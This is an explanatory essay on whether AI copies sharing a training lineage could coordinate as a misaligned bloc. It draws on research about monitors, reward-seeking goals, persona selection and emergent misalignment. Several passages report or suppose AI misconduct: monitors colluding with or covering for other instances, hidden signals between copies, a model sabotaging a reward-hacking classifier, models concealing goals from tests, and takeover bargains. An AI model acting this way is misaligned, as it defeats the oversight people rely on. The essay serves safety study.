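# Shared Training Lineage and Similar Values as a Basis for Coordination Among AI Systems

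## In what ways can two AI systems be the same?

Two AI systems share a training lineage when they descend from the same source model or went through some of the same training steps. Many systems now in use are related in this way, because developers run many copies of a single model, train existing models further for particular jobs, and use one model's outputs to train another. AI safety researchers are interested in shared lineage because models can pass on flaws as well as abilities. If a model has acquired unintended aims, related models may have them too, and systems that share such aims might help one another against the people who run them.

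An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A bloc is a set of AI systems that act together toward a shared outcome, against others if necessary. Whether a shared training lineage could turn misaligned systems into a bloc depends partly on how it makes them similar. Two copies of one model have identical weights, but they may have different instructions, different tasks and no information about each other.

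### From one training run to thousands of agents

Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which transform data step by step through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so the model's abilities come from data rather than being written by hand. The weights store what the network has learned. A developer can copy them like any other file, and the copy will behave as the original does.

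Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which has general knowledge and can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant or agent. Pretraining often takes more computing than any other stage, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) projects that it will cost more than $1 billion for some models by 2027. This expense gives many companies good reason to build on another developer's base model, which helps explain why so many models share one.

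Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower material, such as worked examples of good answers. The resulting model is called a fine-tune. Some fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to reproduce them. The student may differ from the teacher in size and design, so two models can be related through distillation even if they never shared any weights.

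Suppose a software company fine-tunes a base model on code, trains it with reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests, and deploys it as three thousand programming agents. (An agent is an AI system that acts in the world with little human oversight, here by editing files and running programs.) Each agent is an instance, meaning one running use of the model with its own context. The context is everything the instance has received or written so far, including instructions, documents, program results and its own reasoning. The instances are copies because they all run on identical weights. The weights stay fixed while the agents work, so what one agent learns about a customer's database exists only in its context, and the other agents have no access to it. Smaller swarms of this kind are already on sale. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on legal liability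 for AI agents, cites a claim by the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task.

The company also has two models derived from its programming model. One is a monitor, a fine-tuned version that checks the agents' code for security flaws. The other is a small, cheap model that suggests code while employees type. The company made it by distilling the programming model into a different base model.

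Counting computers does not show how many AIs the company has. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a single chip can process several conversations in parallel, while the successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California.

### Hebbar's distinctions

The three thousand agents could be counted as one AI or as three thousand. Arbel and colleagues raise the same puzzle about an assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. Hebbar (2024), in *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, argues that this puzzle combines several questions. Hebbar compares individual actions, which can be as small as a single token, and distinguishes several ways in which any two actions might come from the same AI.

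Two AI systems can be the same in the sense that they come from the same pretraining run. By that test, the company's agents and its monitor are one AI because they share a base model, and the distilled model is another. A stricter test is whether the systems have the same parameters, or weights. The agents still count as one AI, but the monitor does not, because fine-tuning changed its parameters. Hebbar gives three reasons why a shared training history matters for coordination. First, scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate with its overseers, is more correlated across models with this shared history, so if one schemes, the other is more likely to scheme too. Second, if both have misaligned goals, those goals may be similar, which would give the models more reason to work together. Third, models with similar internal representations of the world may more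 easily settle on the same unspoken signal or hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text.

Two AI systems can also share a context, or they can share activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each new token draws on stored results from the tokens before it. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, draws on 64,000 channels from earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. The 64,000 comes from multiplying 8 attention heads, the components that fetch earlier information, by 80 layers and 100 positions. A great deal of information can therefore pass from one point in a text to a later one without appearing in the words.

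Hebbar gives an example where this becomes a security problem. A model writes some Python code in response to a prompt, and the company then appends a second prompt asking the same model to check the code for flaws. Suppose the activations over the original prompt contain a signal that it is time for a joint defection against the company. The model can pick up that signal both when it writes the code and when it reviews it. If the company instead puts a new instruction at the beginning of the text for the review, the model has to compute all the activations afresh, because each one depends on everything that precedes it. It would then have to arrive at the signal a second time. Two systems can also share context without sharing any activations, as when Claude and GPT take turns in one conversation.

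Agents usually run inside a scaffold, ordinary software that calls the model, gives it tools and stores its notes. If the company's scaffold gives all three thousand agents one searchable notebook, they can share knowledge and have somewhere to keep a plan. Hebbar considers shared memory especially important when the weights do not change in use, because the notebook is then the main or only place where an AI can accumulate knowledge, plans or goals. Systems that are not copies of the same model can also share a notebook, so the monitor could read it too.

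Instances of a model can be rewarded together or separately. In reinforcement learning each attempt at a task is an episode, and the reward from one episode does not train the behaviour in another, so two agents that practised on separate tasks had no direct incentive to help each other. If the company had instead given two instances half a mathematics problem each and rewarded both for a correct joint answer, training would have pushed both toward the joint result. Hebbar also describes a single transformer that plays a game as red, blue and green, where the training rewards each colour's moves by that colour's score. This training encourages red moves that support other red moves but does not directly encourage red moves that help green, even though the same weights and a single stream of activations produce the moves of all three colours. However, unless the engineers stop the training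 signal from crossing between colours, it also pushes the computation that the three share toward helping all three.

The last sense on the list is a shared role in training. Suppose the company trains its model on code-writing tasks with test results as the reward and on critique tasks with human ratings. The model will tend to behave similarly across code-writing contexts, and similarly across critique contexts, to the point where it may help to think of two agents in one set of weights. The model can behave differently in the two kinds of context only if it can tell them apart. The senses can conflict in debate, a safety technique in which two AIs argue a question before an AI judge. One model may play all three parts, but the two debaters have symmetrical positions, while the judge had quite different incentives during training. Hebbar is unsure how much weight a shared role deserves.

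### Pando

*The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) offers a comparison from botany that suggests none of these distinctions gives the one correct count of AI systems. Pando is a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, with around 47,000 genetically identical trees that grow from a single root system and weigh an estimated 6,600 tons in total. A woodcutter can fell one tree and leave the others standing, so would count each trunk as an individual. A geneticist would count the whole grove as one organism. A clone planted somewhere else would share Pando's genes but not its roots, and the reverse would be true of a branch from a different aspen grafted onto a Pando trunk. Whether either of them belongs to Pando depends on what the person asking wants to find out.

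A single AI system could mean one conversation with a language model, all the conversations that run on one set of weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through successive updates. One set of weights can also support several personas, which are stable patterns of character that appear in some contexts and not in others. Kulveit thinks a developer with enough data could probably recreate a persona on a different model, much as a branch can be grafted onto another tree. Kulveit also considers whether most current frontier models could form a collective because their training is so similar, and compares this collective to European colonisers, who reshaped continents without a common plan.

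People choose different units for different purposes. Beckmann and Butlin ask where in such a system a mind might be, if there is one. Their leading candidates are the model as it runs in one conversation and two units built around personas. Arbel and colleagues ask whom the law should punish, and they count agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing only one achieves nothing, so the law has to treat the pair as one agent.

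Coordination depends on who the players are. Many safety schemes set one AI to check another and count on the two to behave as opponents. Kulveit proposes an experiment in which a person holds a toothpick in each hand and makes the hands fence for points. A real fight is hard to get, because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about the left, but a sham fight is very easy to stage. A company that monitors its agents with a fine-tune of the same model therefore has reason to wonder whether the two are really opposed. Kulveit also warns of the opposite mistake. People who picture a model as a human individual tend to credit it with steadier and more coherent aims than it has.

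### Four conditions for a bloc

The argument that shared lineage could produce a bloc rests on four conditions:

1. The systems have similar goals.
2. Those goals favour the same outcome.
3. The systems recognise one another, or can at least predict what the others will do.
4. They can act together.

A swarm that does what its owner wants may well meet all four conditions, and then it is simply a good team. The worry is about systems that meet them in pursuit of aims nobody intended. Hebbar's senses of sameness matter for different conditions. Common weights are mainly a reason to expect similar goals and similar choices. A joint reward affects whether the goals favour one outcome, and a common memory gives the systems a way to find each other and to plan. The three thousand agents have identical weights, but they have no common memory or joint reward unless the company arranges it.

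Each condition can fail separately. Systems with a common ancestor may have different goals. After long training on test results, the programming agents might aim to make tests pass by any means, while the monitor, after training on human ratings, might aim for approval. They could still find a common interest, but it would not come from their shared lineage.

Two systems' goals can also match word for word but favour different outcomes. For example, two copies might each want to receive a reward themselves. This is an indexical goal, meaning one that refers to its holder. If the company has only one reward to give, their goals conflict.

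Two copies with the same goal may be unable to recognize each other. Suppose agents 1,204 and 1,205 both want the company's activity logs switched off, and each would act only with the other's help. Each receives a message supposedly from a fellow copy, but neither acts because the message might equally come from an engineer running a test. It also matters what a model takes itself to be. A reader's comment under Hebbar's post proposes "revealed identity" as a further sense of sameness, meaning that an AI thinks of the other as itself, so far as it thinks about such things at all, and cooperates with it accordingly. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction. A model that identifies with its parameters, its objective or its preferences can have a self that exists in many places at once and need not end when one instance does. A model that identifies with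 its own instance should not regard an identical deployment elsewhere as itself.

Finally, two copies may have the same goal and recognize each other as copies, but have no way to act on that goal. The company could run each agent in a sealed environment without a network connection, give it write access to only one customer's files, and delete it when the task closes. If the agents' goal required a change to the company's central servers, neither could make that change or help the other make it.

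## Do copies with identical goals want the same outcome?

Two copies that each want a reward for themselves are rivals if there is only one reward, but they are not rivals if both want a particular server switched off, because either will be satisfied if the other does it. "Want" here means only that a system tends to choose actions that bring an outcome about. Philosophers have studied this difference since at least the 1970s, mostly as a puzzle about the word "I".

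### Goals with and without an "I"

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed from the start that some shopper was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he believed "I am making a mess". Any other description of the culprit would have had this effect only if Perry also knew that it fitted him. "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it.

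In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, so a complete description of the world leaves this out. Lewis concluded that beliefs and desires concern both a world and one's position in it, and he called such attitudes *de se*, or "about oneself".

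A goal can be written as a utility function. Let *w* be a complete account of how things turn out, and let *i* be one agent's position in it, such as that of the instance working on a certain customer's database. An impersonal goal is a function U(*w*), which scores outcomes the same way regardless of which agent is scoring them. An indexical goal is a function U(*w*, *i*), whose score also depends on the agent's position. Copies share the function, but each uses its own position, so copy *i* ranks outcomes by U(*w*, *i*) and copy *j* ranks them by U(*w*, *j*).

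Suppose U(*w*, *i*) is the reward that copy *i* receives in outcome *w*. If *i* receives 1 and *j* receives nothing in one outcome, and the amounts are reversed in another, the two copies rank these outcomes in opposite orders. But both prefer an outcome in which each receives 1 to one in which neither receives anything. Copies with indexical goals can therefore have common interests, but whether they agree depends on the options available. Copies with an impersonal goal rank every pair of outcomes alike, and can disagree only about facts or the best means.

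Moral philosophers draw a parallel distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons, terms that Derek Parfit introduced and Thomas Nagel adopted. A parent's reason to feed her own child is agent-relative because it refers back to her. A reason to see that children in general have enough to eat is agent-neutral. Two parents who follow the same rule, "feed your own child", may still come into conflict if there isn't enough food for both children.

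An AI system must be able to represent "I" to have indexical goals. *De dicto and de se reference matters for alignment* argues that "I" should not work like an ordinary name. If it did, the system would have to look up whom the name refers to and then translate the answer back into "the agent whose effectors this mind controls" (effectors are whatever carries out an agent's actions) before it could act. The post compares this to looking up a word in an English-Spanish dictionary and then looking up the Spanish word to find out what it means. On this account, "I" refers to whichever agent the thinker controls. An instance of Claude controls only its own outputs, so its "I" refers to that instance alone, while the name "Claude" covers every instance of the model.

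### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Suppose two copies must each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives copy A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So if each copy values only its own payoff, defection is dominant, meaning it is better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. If the copies instead value the total payoff, cooperation is dominant, because it yields a total of 6 rather than 5 if B cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if B defects. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and in each case the copies' goals are identical. Some decision theorists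 think that even selfish copies might cooperate here, because the choices of similar reasoners are linked.

A range of goals lies between these two. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that an agent should weight each entity's wellbeing by how much of the agent's own pattern of memories, traits and relationships that entity carries. The agent maximises Σ *c* · *w*, where *w* now stands for an entity's wellbeing and *c* for its connectedness to the agent. Egoism is the extreme case in which *c* is 1 for the running instance and 0 for everything else, while utilitarianism sets *c* to 1 for every sentient creature.

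The payoffs above show how much connectedness cooperation needs. Suppose each copy gives its own payoff a weight of 1 and the other's a weight of *c*. If B cooperates, A gets 3 + 3*c* from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so it cooperates only if *c* is above 2/3. If B defects, A gets 5*c* from cooperating and 1 + *c* from defecting, so it cooperates only if *c* is above 1/4. The same holds for B, so each copy cooperates whatever the other does if *c* is above 2/3, and defects whatever the other does if *c* is below 1/4. Between the two thresholds, each copy does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Each would prefer to be the one that defects, so copies that care about each other a good deal can still be in conflict.

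### What training might make a model want

Nobody can yet infer a model's goals from its training procedure. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lays out many hypotheses about what an AI's goals might be, and settles on one only because the accompanying scenario about the near future of AI required it. The hypotheses differ in how much the AI would count as "I".

| Goal | What it refers to | Do two copies on separate jobs want the same outcome? |
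|---|---|---|
| Reward for this action | One step of one instance | No |
| Reward on this episode | All the actions that share one reward | Only if the jobs share a reward |
| Completion of this user's task | One user's instructions | Only if the users' aims agree |
| Survival of this instance | One running process | No, if they compete for resources |
| Survival of these weights | Every copy | Yes |
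| A state of the world | No particular agent | Yes |

Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, groups several of these goals into a family in *Fitness-Seekers*. It uses "fitness-seeker" for an AI that pursues high reward, strong reinforcement of its behaviour or continued use by its developer. Such goals are simple and apply in every training context. A schemer with some remote ambition also has a single goal, but it has to work out repeatedly that performing well in training serves that goal. If this extra reasoning never changes the model's behaviour in training, the reasoning might fade or never arise, which would leave a fitness-seeker.

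Redwood Research describes the scope of such goals in terms of an action's "terminal allies", the actions that unconditionally work toward the same thing. If a model seeks reward on the episode, an action's terminal allies are all the actions that share its reward. An episode need not match one conversation. If a developer scores a model's code and then separately scores its confession of any cheating, the code and the confession belong to different episodes. If several instances work on parts of a problem and share one score, they are in the same episode. A model that treated its entire deployment as a single episode would count all of its actions there as allies, and it would have enough time for a takeover to be a practical way to get reward.

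A goal can also be narrower than an episode. Basic reinforcement learning strengthens the action at time *t* in proportion to its return, the sum of rewards from then on, with later ones discounted: G<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+2</sub> + …, where γ is the discount factor. With one reward at the end and no discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, so a model whose only goal is the return on its current action behaves like one whose goal is the reward for the whole episode. When rewards arrive at several points, the two models can behave differently. A model with the narrower goal places no terminal value on the returns of its other actions, so its goals at two steps in the same conversation may conflict.

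The scope of the goal matters a lot when a company uses one copy to monitor another. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that one reward-seeking instance would readily report another if rewarded for it. The monitor gains nothing from the other instance's success and risks a low score if it hides the misconduct. This protection weakens as the models improve. If an attack is too subtle for the developers to confirm, the monitor has no reason to expect a reward for reporting it. The attacking instance might also promise to reward the monitor after a takeover. Redwood Research thinks highly capable systems would probably find a way to cooperate despite selfish goals if a takeover were the most reliable way for each to get what it wants.

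### Does reward training favour indexical goals?

The case for indexical goals begins with Hebbar's point, in *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, that the reward from one episode does not train behaviour in another. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* builds on this by comparing models that seek reward on the current episode with models that seek reward for a wider self, such as all instances with the same weights. If training episodes never affect one another, a model with the wider goal may get just as much reward, so training can leave that goal in place. Once episodes interact, the wider goal reduces the model's reward.

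In confession training, for example, a model that cares about reward for all its instances may keep quiet about a trick it used, because a confession would let the developers close the loophole and future instances would lose the benefit. Its incomplete confession scores badly, and the training algorithm updates the model away from whatever produced it. In a shared codebase, a model with the wider goal would neglect its own part of the project to help another instance, and it would lose reward if the developer scores each part separately. It might also waste steps leaving hints for later episodes. According to the post, the change from the wider goal to the narrow one could be quite small, since both aim at reward and only the model's idea of itself has to shift. A model that wants paperclips can wait, because it knows it cannot get them during training, but a model that wants reward for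 its other instances is constantly tempted to help them. Each time it does, training has another chance to remove the goal.

Alex Meinke, an AI safety researcher, has objected to two arguments for indexical goals, one of which concerns pretraining. According to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a model learns personas in pretraining because they help it predict text. Later training may then select one of these personas along with its goals, and the argument is that those goals will be indexical. Meinke replies that the same reasoning could favour goals about something in the real world over goals confined to one run. As mild evidence, he cites an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat for reward tried to sabotage research against such cheating, apparently so that future instances could get reward more easily.

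In a transcript from this research, the model had to write instructions for a classifier that would detect reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the developers did not intend. It reasoned about how to subtly weaken the classifier, even though the classifier would not be used on its own episode. A model that cared only about its current reward would have had no reason to do this. But the researchers had built this model to exhibit reward hacking, though they used training environments from real production. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* reports on a different reward-hacking model, which showed no misaligned behaviour on a subset of those researchers' evaluations. Learning to reward hack therefore does not always make a model more broadly misaligned, let alone make it care about other instances' rewards.

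The other argument Meinke addresses is that training several agents together forces each of them to look after itself. He finds this plausible, but he expects that current training contains substantially more tasks that reward cooperation than contests between agents. Developers often train a model to finish a long task by sending out copies of itself as sub-agents, or by carrying on from a compressed summary of its history. To succeed, the model has to treat other instances, or later stretches of the same job, as part of one effort.

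The two sides agree fairly closely on the mechanism and differ mainly on what training will look like. Scoring each sub-agent on its own part of the work rewards selfishness, while scoring all of them on the finished product rewards teamwork. But sub-agents that share a score are in the same episode by Redwood Research's definition, so a model could learn to help every sub-agent on its own job and remain indifferent to copies on other jobs. Meinke's point supports a larger "I", but extending that "I" to every copy of the model requires further generalisation.

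*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* tentatively estimates what near-future reward-seekers will want. It gives a 55% chance that they seek reward only on the current episode. It gives a 25% chance that they seek reward beyond it and protect this goal by behaving during training as if they did not have it, and a 20% chance that they have the wider goal but do not protect it this way. These are one author's judgments, but they imply a 45% chance that reward-seeking copies would care about one another's reward.

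Developers may unintentionally raise the chance that copies want the same outcome when they choose which models to release. A model that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from being deployed, so it may reveal its goal if a test offers it control of its own reward, whereas a model that wants reward for its future instances has a reason to hide its goal. If developers discard the models they catch, the remaining models will tend to have goals that extend across copies.

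Goals may also change after release. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research worries that one instance might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because its task was unusually ambitious, and pass it to others through shared memory or notes. The paper gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself Mecha-Hitler on X as an accidental trait spread from post to post. A goal that spreads this way needs to arise only once, so even if most copies are selfish at the start of a deployment, that gives limited reassurance about their goals at the end.

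In a discussion of deals with early misaligned AIs, Redwood Research expects many such systems either to have clearly self-regarding preferences or to be very unsure what they would value after reflection. That uncertainty would make them less sure that other AIs share their goals. A reader objected that an AI can doubt its own values without becoming less sure that others' values are similar, since it might believe that reflection leads misaligned systems to the same values. The objection is stronger for copies because they start reflecting from the same weights, though copies in different contexts may not reflect on the same things.

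### Goals held for a model or a character

Copies can have a goal that refers to its holder and still want the same outcome. If "I" means the model's weights rather than a single instance, the goal refers to the same thing in every copy, so all of them rank outcomes alike, just as they would with an impersonal goal. They would still conflict with a different model that had the same goal for itself. A plan to replace the model with a successor would threaten all of the copies at once, while shutting down a single instance might matter little to any of them.

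Copies could want the same outcome if each wants the model to remain in use. Redwood Research describes an influence-seeker, an AI that wants its own patterns of thought to shape the work AIs do after release and will give up reward to achieve this. As a monitor, it might keep quiet about another instance because it expects that reporting it would lead the developers to withdraw the whole model, including the monitor. An AI that seeks only reward on the current episode would not have this reason to keep quiet.

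There are reasons to think a model might identify with its weights rather than with a single instance. People write about AI systems in the singular, by model name, and models learn from that text. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company aims for, is meant to provide "a stable foundation of identity" through constraints that all instances share. If training on this character comes before most of the reinforcement learning, a model that starts to seek reward may already think of itself as the weights, or even as every model called Claude. However, Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about the end of a conversation, which is consistent with identifying at least partly with one instance.

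*The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper on how AI systems understand themselves, gave models various identities and asked them to rate offers to switch to another. These identities included the single conversation, the weights, the character and the whole family of related models. The models generally preferred coherent identities, but different models leaned toward different ones. The paper also found that telling a model to adopt a different scale of identity could change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

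The follow-up study *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* complicates the first of these results. It gave models self-contradictory identities through the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and found that models could prefer to keep such an identity even when offered a coherent one. A weaker form of the pattern also appeared in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it is probably not just due to older models missing the contradictions. Coherence therefore does not reliably predict which identity a model will keep.

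A rating in a conversation is also weak evidence of what a model would do when much is at stake. The effect of instructions is more informative about copies. If a few lines of text can change what a model counts as "I", two instances with identical weights may differ on whether they are the same self. The first could regard the second as itself while the second regards the first as a stranger. The first would then make sacrifices that the second would not return.

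### Emulated brains, superorganisms and clans

Economists and futurists considered cooperation between copies before language models existed, in work on brain emulation. A whole brain emulation would be software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Its owner could copy it like any other program. The copies would start with human goals, many of them indexical, since people generally want to keep living and to have their own money.

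Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that selection could produce superorganisms, groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. An emulation that accepts deletion after finishing its task, for the sake of goals it shares with its copies, can do work that a more self-protective emulation would refuse. Groups of such emulations could outcompete others and become a larger share of the population. Shulman adds that their close coordination might help solve global problems but could also make them more dangerous to human values.

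In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects a looser bond between copies. His basic group is the clan, all the copies that descend from one original human. He predicts that members of a clan would trust one another more than they trust outsiders, and that clans would become important units in finance, law and politics. Members would still hold different jobs and have their own interests. A clan is therefore more like a very close family than a single organism, and its members can trust one another without always wanting the same outcome.

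The usual objection to both forecasts is that copies grow apart as they gather different experiences. Parfit's Branch Line case gives a reason to think that they would at least start close. As Moore and Gottlieb summarise it in *Never forget where you came from*, a person's copy is someone else, but the person has as much reason for special concern about the copy's future as about his own. Hendrycks starts from a similar view but holds that concern fades as copies diverge. Shutting down one branch just after a fork loses almost nothing, because the other branch still has nearly all of the same history. But a temporary sub-agent that builds up enough history of its own may begin to have a reason to resist deletion.

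Under Hendrycks's formula for connectedness, this fading is surprisingly fast. The formula treats an agent's pattern as a set of independent pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece equally among all the agents that carry it. If two copies share a fraction *f* of their pattern and the rest is private to each, then for the first copy, its own connectedness is 1 − *f*/2 and the other's is *f*/2. At the moment of copying, *f* is 1, so the copies count equally and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma above. Cooperation stops being dominant once more than one fifth of the pattern is private.

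The threshold drops steeply in larger groups, because more copies divide the credit for what they share, while each keeps full credit for what it alone remembers. With *n* copies, cooperation between any two of them stops being dominant when the private part exceeds 1/(2*n* + 1). For the three thousand programming agents, this is one part in 6,001. What an agent remembers from a few hours' work on a customer's database might exceed that, depending on how one measures information. Hendrycks presents the formula as a starting point and says a better one may exist. His prediction that highly capable AIs will converge on this kind of concern is also largely untested.

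Unlike emulated people, language models with fixed weights lose their separate experience when a company starts a fresh instance without the old notes. Agents that last for one short task have little time to grow apart, but agents that keep private memories for months are closer to the emulations Hanson had in mind, and their shared origin is a poorer guide to what each will want.

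## Is misalignment a property of the weights or of the role a context elicits?

Copies of a model have the same weights, but they may have different goals in different contexts. A language model can write as a nurse, a pirate or a bored teenager, depending on the text it receives, and each of these characters has its own aims. If a misaligned aim belongs to one such character, a copy has that aim only while its context elicits that character.

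This suggests two pictures of how a model gets its goals. In the first, training builds a goal into the weights and every instance has it in every context, much as a chess program plays to win from any position. In the second, the weights can produce many characters and the context selects one. The software company's three thousand programming agents would automatically share a misaligned goal under the first picture, but under the second they would share it only when their contexts elicit the same character.

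### From simulators to personas

The second picture owes much to "Simulators", an essay published in 2022 under the name janus. It treated a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulations it runs. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described chatbots as systems that play a role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites both as forerunners of Anthropic's version of the idea.

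They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a great many personas, because predicting text about people requires keeping track of what they want and know. For example, a story might say that Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, and that David secretly wants the job himself. To continue the story well, a model has to track what each of them wants and knows. Post-training, the stages that turn a base model into a product, then uses dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant to refine the model's version of that character. On this account, people who use Claude are mostly dealing with the Assistant.

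A persona can behave differently in different contexts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, with the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends. Two copies of a model that act differently may therefore still have the same persona. One might delete a customer's old files while the other preserves them, each trying to do what its customer asked.

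*R²A* (2026), a paper on training models to play assigned personas, expresses the account as a formula. In simplified form, with *z* standing for a persona, it is:

P(behaviour | context) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(*z* | context) × P(behaviour | context, *z*)

The first factor is how likely the context is to bring out persona *z*, and the second is how likely that persona is to behave in a given way in that context. Copies share both functions because they share weights, but they can have different personas because their contexts differ. The first picture is the special case where one persona has nearly all the probability in every context. The two pictures therefore differ by degree, and experiments can measure how much a misaligned persona's probability depends on what the model has just read.

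### How narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour

Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in many other ways. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the assistant did not warn them about it. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do with one wish.

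Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe a model trained on insecure code that sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although none of this appeared in the training examples. Models with this broad misalignment also scored only 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, which was lower than the original model's score. In two control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and training on the same insecure code had no such effect on the standard questions when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The insecure code seems to matter mainly because of what it implies about the character who wrote it.

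Owain Evans, who took part in the original study, explained the usual account of this to Qureshi in a 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Pretraining data contain few characters as odd as an assistant that sabotages Python code but is kind and honest about everything else. A generally malicious character is much more familiar to the model, so it is easier for the model to adopt when training requires the Assistant to write sabotaged code.

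As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that before fine-tuning the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a generally malicious Assistant, 1 in a million to one that is malicious only about code, and the rest to a careful one. Suppose that either malicious Assistant plants a flaw in half its programs, while the careful one makes such a mistake in 1% of them. After six flawed programs, the generally malicious Assistant is more than 15 million times as probable as the careful one. It is still 1,000 times as probable as the one that is malicious only about code, because both are equally likely to write those programs.

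Adding harmless conversations to the training data would distinguish between the two malicious characters. If the generally malicious character answers an ordinary question harmlessly half the time, and the one that misbehaves only in code always does, ten harmless answers reduce the first character's probability relative to the second by a factor of 1,024. The two are then about equally probable, and further harmless answers favour the second. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as literally this kind of update, and Evans says that nobody has a full explanation. Neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours without generalising them.

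Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice.

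Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written example of bad advice, yet misalignment still spread. They take this as a hint that training drew on something already present in the model. Some of the model's written reasoning mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona" or being "AntiGPT", which is consistent with this interpretation.

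These experiments used deliberately bad artificial data. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The misalignment caused by insecure code was also easy to reverse, at least on the questions they asked, where further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1%.

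### Persona directions

If fine-tuning brings out a character that the model had already learned, the model's activations should contain signs of this. A token's activations at any layer form a point in a high-dimensional space, and some directions in this space correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs, a method called steering.

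Wang and colleagues searched for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data and got about 2.1 million features. They then compared the model's activations on the same questions before and after the bad fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. They steered the model with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

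The most powerful feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in pretraining documents on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, before any misalignment appeared in the models' answers. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

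OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later examined features that the bad fine-tuning had weakened. The feature that weakened most is normally active at the start of every assistant reply and on explanatory web pages. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all of the misaligned models. But removing protective features like it from the original model often did little to make it misaligned. So the bad fine-tuning seems to both strengthen a harmful character and weaken the default one.

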